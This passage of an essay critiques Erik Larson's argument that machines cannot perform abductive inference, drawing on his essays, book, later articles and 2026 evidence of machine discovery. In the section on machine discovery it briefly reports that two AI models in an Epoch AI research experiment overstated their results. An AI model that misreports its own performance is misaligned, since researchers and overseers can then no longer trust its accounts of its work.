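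Lanier was less convincing about catastrophe. He imagined someone printing cheap assassination drones and said the drones would be the problem whether teenagers or an AI directed them, so society should work on controlling the drones. That is sensible advice about a weapon we already know about, but it doesn't help much against the machine Bostrom had in mind, which would be better than people at finding new ways to act on the world.

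Larson's later use of "myth" overlaps with Lanier's but is narrower. In the 2021 book he defines the AI myth as the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that we are already on the path to it. He says the belief that true AI is possible is not the myth. Lanier went further and called AI a fake thing, a religious story that people had added to some useful techniques. He compared the singularity to the end of days, and the owners of the biggest computers to a priesthood.

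Larson acknowledged part of this debt in the essay, where he credited Lanier, Carr and others with seeing a mythology around AI that resembled a new and false religion. In the book he twice quotes Lanier's *You Are Not a Gadget* on a generation with "a reduced expectation of what a person can be", which is nearly the same as the essay's claim about standards. It is unclear whether he also took the word "myth" from the Edge talk. Other people were using it in 2014, as in the title of the blog essay *Is AI a Myth*.

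Broad (2021), in *Ghosts in the machine*, traced the book's argument back to the *Atlantic* essay and thought Larson had overlooked some of the plainest harms. Her example was Google Translate, which had translated a female doctor as male because male doctors appear more often in the texts it learned from. She found it odd that he barely mentioned such biases, since they would have supported his case against current methods.

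The book improves on the essay's conditional argument. Larson now attacks only the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, so his argument no longer requires that computers be incapable of intelligence. He also describes the harm more precisely, arguing that people who think existing methods are bound to succeed have little reason to look for new ideas. This harm is serious only if existing methods are inadequate, and the *Atlantic* essay gives no technical reason to think they are. It doesn't mention abduction or distinguish between kinds of inference.

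## How did the argument about inference begin, and what did the book make of it?

"'Swarm' Science", probably from 2015, is the earliest known piece in which Larson names abduction. It also gives a technical reason for doubting existing methods, which the *Atlantic* essay did not. Larson was writing about neuroscience, where Europe's Human Brain Project and America's BRAIN Initiative had begun to spend large sums on brain data and computers to process it. He thought that only minds can come up with theories, and that the most enthusiastic researchers were leaving that job to machines.

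### "'Swarm' Science"

Larson took the word "swarm" from Sean Hill, a leading contributor to the Human Brain Project, and used it as a criticism. In a swarm, each scientist adds a little to a framework that is already in place. In the text that survives as *On our latter day frankensteins and the end of science*, Larson argued roughly as follows:

1. Science makes its great advances when someone proposes a theory that explains the data in a new way.
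2. Machine learning is induction, so it finds patterns in data.
3. Proposing a theory takes abduction, and machines "aren't gaining abductive inference powers".
4. A project that collects data and waits for a theory to emerge will therefore stall.

His main example was Copernicus, whose achievement, he wrote, was "not to analyze data but effectively to ignore it". That is wrong, because Copernicus used Ptolemy's observations and added some of his own. He changed the explanation. About every 26 months Mars appears to stop, move backwards against the stars for some weeks, then go forwards again. Ptolemy had reproduced this by putting Mars on a small circle whose centre travelled around the Earth. Copernicus said that the Earth and Mars both go around the Sun, and that the Earth, on a smaller and faster orbit, regularly overtakes Mars. If that were true, the backward motion would be a matter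 of course, and this reasoning has the form Peirce gave to abduction.

Larson put the point better in a 2021 interview with Mind Matters. He said astronomers had spent centuries fitting their data to the wrong curve, so an AI system would only have helped them improve the Earth-centred model.

He aimed the third step at Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, who had published "The End of Theory" in 2008 (Larson wrote 2007). Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI can't replace science* quotes Anderson's main claim, that with petabytes of data "correlation is enough" and scientists can stop looking for models. Larson replied that machines can't do abduction and so can't take over the work of theory. But Anderson thought that nobody would need theories, and hadn't said that machines would produce them.

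Correlations often stop holding when circumstances change, and without a theory it is hard to tell when they will. Google Flu Trends, which started in the same year as Anderson's article, estimated flu cases from people's Google searches. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of flu-related visits to doctors was about twice the official one, probably because alarming news had made healthy people search too.

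### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Human Brain Project, told a TED audience in 2009 that he could build a simulated human brain within ten years. Ten years later, Orbiter recalled that he was going to send a hologram to talk to the audience if he succeeded. He told an interviewer, who later wrote about it in Scientific American, that the simulation would be conscious and speak languages. In 2013 the European Commission promised his plan €1 billion over ten years. Under the plan, researchers would use measurements from many laboratories to build detailed models of neurons, then connect the models on supercomputers.

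Larson objected that nobody can combine results in this way without already having a theory of the brain, for example about which details of a neuron matter. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists with related worries sent the Commission an open letter, which several hundred others later signed. They complained that the project was too narrow and badly run, and that it had just cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from its core programme. They threatened a boycott if the Commission did not act.

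A mediation panel largely agreed with them in March 2015, and Markram lost control of the project. His successors focused on brain atlases, software and computing facilities for other scientists. When the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about €600 million, and nobody had simulated a whole human brain.

Larson was right about the main goal. But in the 2021 interview he called the project "a total failure", which is unfair to the atlases. He also guessed that it had wasted €10 billion, more than ten times what it cost. Its failure is weak evidence about inference, because Markram's team was mostly trying to build a simulation, not training a machine to look for theories, and the protesters blamed the project's scope and management. The episode does support Larson's narrower point that scientists still need a theory, however much data they collect.

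### From the essay to the book

A single remark in "'Swarm' Science" became the framework of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2014 Larson had called people's sense of what is relevant a mystery, but the book treats it as a kind of inference. On this view, someone who reads that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" infers that "it" is probably the table, since a Styrofoam table would make the crash unsurprising. According to William Hasselberger's review in The New Atlantis, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (2021), Larson follows Peirce in finding abduction even in ordinary vision, as when someone recognizes an azalea.

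In the introduction, Larson argues that general intelligence needs abduction, whereas early AI researchers programmed deduction and today's researchers rely on induction. Each kind of inference is distinct, so progress with one is not progress towards another. In an interview for TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he added that deduction and induction "can't be combined to get a third". On this argument, more data and faster computers won't help either. The November 2014 post had said that human and machine intelligence differ in kind without giving a general reason, which this argument supplies.

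Most of the early material found a place in this scheme:

| Early material | Place in the book | Its use there |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | Chapter 18, among other places | Still "a fraud", and now also a joke about how to achieve nothing |
| Winograd schemas | Chapters 13 and 14, on inference and language | Understanding a pronoun becomes an example of abduction |
| Watson | Part Two, on inference | A hybrid of methods that still lacks general understanding |
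| Self-driving cars | Chapter 18 | The difficulty is now rare events missing from the training data |
| Swarm science and the Human Brain Project | Chapters 16 and 18 | Harm that the AI myth does to research |
| The humanist complaint | Chapter 18 | Norbert Wiener joins Jaron Lanier |

Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave Larson an economic explanation for swarm science. In a manuscript from the early 1950s, Wiener criticised "megabuck science", large projects controlled by government departments and corporations. Nobody can predict a new idea, so investing in one early looks unwise to anyone who needs a quick return. Larson concluded in the last chapter, *The End of Science?*, that big technology companies would invest in narrow applications rather than new ideas.

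The opening chapters were new as well. In them, Larson describes how Alan Turing's doctoral thesis distinguished a mathematician's intuition, the spontaneous judgement that something is true, from ingenuity, the skill of arranging a proof. Larson thinks that Turing had dropped this distinction by 1950 and reduced intelligence to problem-solving, and that the whole field then inherited this error.

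In the book, Larson drops his "maybe forever" from 2014 and says he can't prove that AI overlords will never appear. A reviewer for the Independent Institute noticed that this doesn't fit the subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, and suggested changing "Can't" to "Don't". But Larson had become more certain about existing methods. In the last chapter he calls deep learning a dead end and says that induction is "provably distinct" from abduction, so that "there is no bridge from the one to the other".

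### Does the argument work?

The three forms of inference are distinct, but that distinction applies to arguments and doesn't determine what a machine trained by induction will be able to do. "Induction" describes how engineers adjust the numbers in a neural network until it predicts its training examples well. The finished network may compute many kinds of things, just as people can reason even though natural selection, which produced them, does not.

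Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives an example of how this might happen. Suppose a model has to predict the name after "the murderer was" at the end of a detective story it has never seen. It will do best if it can work out who did it. Training may or may not produce that ability, but the difference between induction and abduction doesn't rule it out.

Researchers have tried something like this on Larson's favourite case, Copernicus. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks*, gave a network the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, and trained it to predict later ones. The network came to store the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, which are central to Copernicus's model. It had help that Copernicus didn't have, since its designers had made it look for a few quantities that change in a simple way.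 Although a person then had to recognise what those quantities meant, the network found them by fitting data.

Larson also wrote in the introduction that no one was working on abduction "at all", but programs for it existed long before the book. In abductive logic programming, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, a programmer lists the assumptions a program may make, and the program searches for those that would logically imply the observations. Bayesian networks compare explanations by probability. Larson told TechTalks that abductive logic programming is a variant of deduction and that Bayesian networks are a variant of induction, and in the book he calls such work "abduction in name only".

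The wet street is an example of what he means. Suppose that on a night with a dry forecast the chance of rain is 10% and the chance of a visit from the cleaning truck is 5%. Either would certainly wet the street. Rain leaves the roofs dry 1% of the time, and the truck leaves them dry 95% of the time. You see that the roofs are dry. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 for rain and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the truck, so the truck is 47.5 times as likely as rain. A computer can do this calculation easily. But the street may be wet because a film crew hosed it down for a night scene, and the program can't include that explanation unless somebody has given it information about film crews.

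So "abduction" can mean ranking explanations or inventing them, and I don't think Larson can have it both ways.

If abduction includes ranking known explanations, computers were doing it decades ago. But if it means only inventing new ones, most everyday reasoning doesn't qualify, because the person at the window already knows about rain and cleaning trucks. The Independent Institute's reviewer similarly complained that Larson uses "abduction" as a catch-all for human intelligence.

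Larson's best reply is that the hard part is calling to mind, out of everything you know, the two or three possibilities worth ranking. The old programs couldn't do that. His reply applies much less well to language models, which suggest rain, trucks, burst pipes and film crews as soon as someone asks why a street is wet.

The mathematician William Dembski defends Larson in a post listed by Mind Matters News, arguing that data never determine which explanation is right. That is true, but people face this problem as much as computers do. Le Verrier, for example, had excellent data on Mercury and still proposed a planet that didn't exist.

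Hasselberger objected that Larson makes abduction too central. He argued that much of ordinary life, such as talking to a friend, has no set objective and isn't an attempt to explain anything. Abduction does have an objective, he said, and one could imagine training an algorithm to meet it. If he is right, the ability Larson calls impossible for current methods is one of the easier parts of human intelligence to reproduce.

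### Machine discovery in 2026

The best recent evidence against Larson comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to a new point. One such map is F(x, y) = (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is a constant other than zero has another polynomial map that undoes it. A single polynomial map that has such a determinant and sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture.

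By July 2026 someone had found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the help of Anthropic's model Fable. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to check but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Larson had told TechTalks that in machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak". The counterexample can't have been in the data in any ordinary sense, since nobody had known of one.

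Finding the counterexample wasn't an abduction in Peirce's sense, because a counterexample doesn't explain a surprising fact. People had also chosen the problem long before, and Larson counts choosing problems as part of a mathematician's intuition. But finding it did require making a good guess from an enormous range of possibilities, which Larson had said machines couldn't do.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) was much less favorable. Epoch's researchers asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

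Larson could fairly cite this result. Inventing a training method is more like ordinary science than finding a counterexample is, because no quick calculation can show whether an idea is right. But Epoch AI compared the models with a human idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers don't have such an idea in a typical month either. The result shows that two models were bad at one such task, which is far from showing that there is no bridge.

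A more direct test would start with surprising, unpublished laboratory results. Models and scientists would propose explanations separately, and experimenters would then test the explanations without knowing which came from models.

### Larson's views since the book

Larson has kept his basic position but given up some of the claims around it. In *Don't Expect AI to Revolutionize Science* (Mind Matters News, 2023), he argued that AI works "downstream" of theory. His example was halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with a neural network. Biologists already knew what antibiotics were and how cells worked, he said, and the network only looked for new candidates within that knowledge. This is a reasonable account of halicin, which the network picked out from a library of existing compounds, but it doesn't show that every later system will be confined in the same way.

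In 2025 he turned to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. His series *AI in Biology*, for Mind Matters News, concentrated on intrinsically disordered proteins, which never settle into one stable shape. AlphaFold had learned from proteins that do, and Larson regarded this as a basic limitation rather than a temporary bug. He wrote that AlphaFold was "hardly" a revolution in structural biology.

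Jed Macosko, a biophysicist at Wake Forest University, replied in *Can AlphaFold Handle Disordered Proteins?* (2025). He agreed that AlphaFold can't predict how a protein's shape changes from one nanosecond to the next, and that 30–50% of human proteins have at least one disordered section. But he compared AlphaFold to GPS, and earlier researchers to bematists, people paid in ancient times to pace out long distances. Even if GPS had failed over water, he wrote, no bematist would have denied that it was revolutionary. He also expected better AI to answer most of the remaining questions about disordered proteins.

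Macosko has the stronger argument about the word "revolution". In 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without giving biologists a theory of how it folds, so it isn't evidence that machines can do abduction. It is closer to what Anderson hoped for in 2008, predictions useful enough that many people can do without an explanation.

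Larson had more difficulty with language models. At one point in 2025 he put progress towards real generalization at "nil". In an article that September, however, he adopted the term "Wide AI" for a category between narrow AI and AGI, which his 2014 posts had left no room for. In the second part of that article, *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025), he called the models "induction engines, not minds". He also gave a new argument, that automating a problem always narrows it because engineers must represent it in a form a computer can use and specify the steps for solving it. But every program needs a representation and a series of steps, so his argument would mean that no program could ever be general, a question he had left open in 2021. Text is also hardly a narrow representation, since people can describe almost any problem in it.

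By April 2026 Larson was giving more weight to other problems. In *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (2026), he argued that nobody knows how a system connects a word such as "cup" to a cup on a table, and that models still confuse correlation with causation. He expected them to do worse when someone describes a slightly unusual physical situation, such as a container with an odd opening. A researcher could check that prediction in an afternoon, unlike the claim that there is no bridge to abduction.

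Larson made his largest concession later in the year, in *After AI*. He wrote that language models were a "quantum jump" in his own field, and that Anthropic's model had "impressively" answered the hard language questions in his book. He added that Anthropic had used the book for training, so the training data may have included some of the answers, and that he had joined a class action against the company over it. But he no longer based his argument on the models' mistakes. He was disappointed that engineers had got so far by adding computing power and relaxing a technical constraint, and that "we didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves". He had made much the same complaint about the Human Brain Project, though this time he was complaining about technology that worked.
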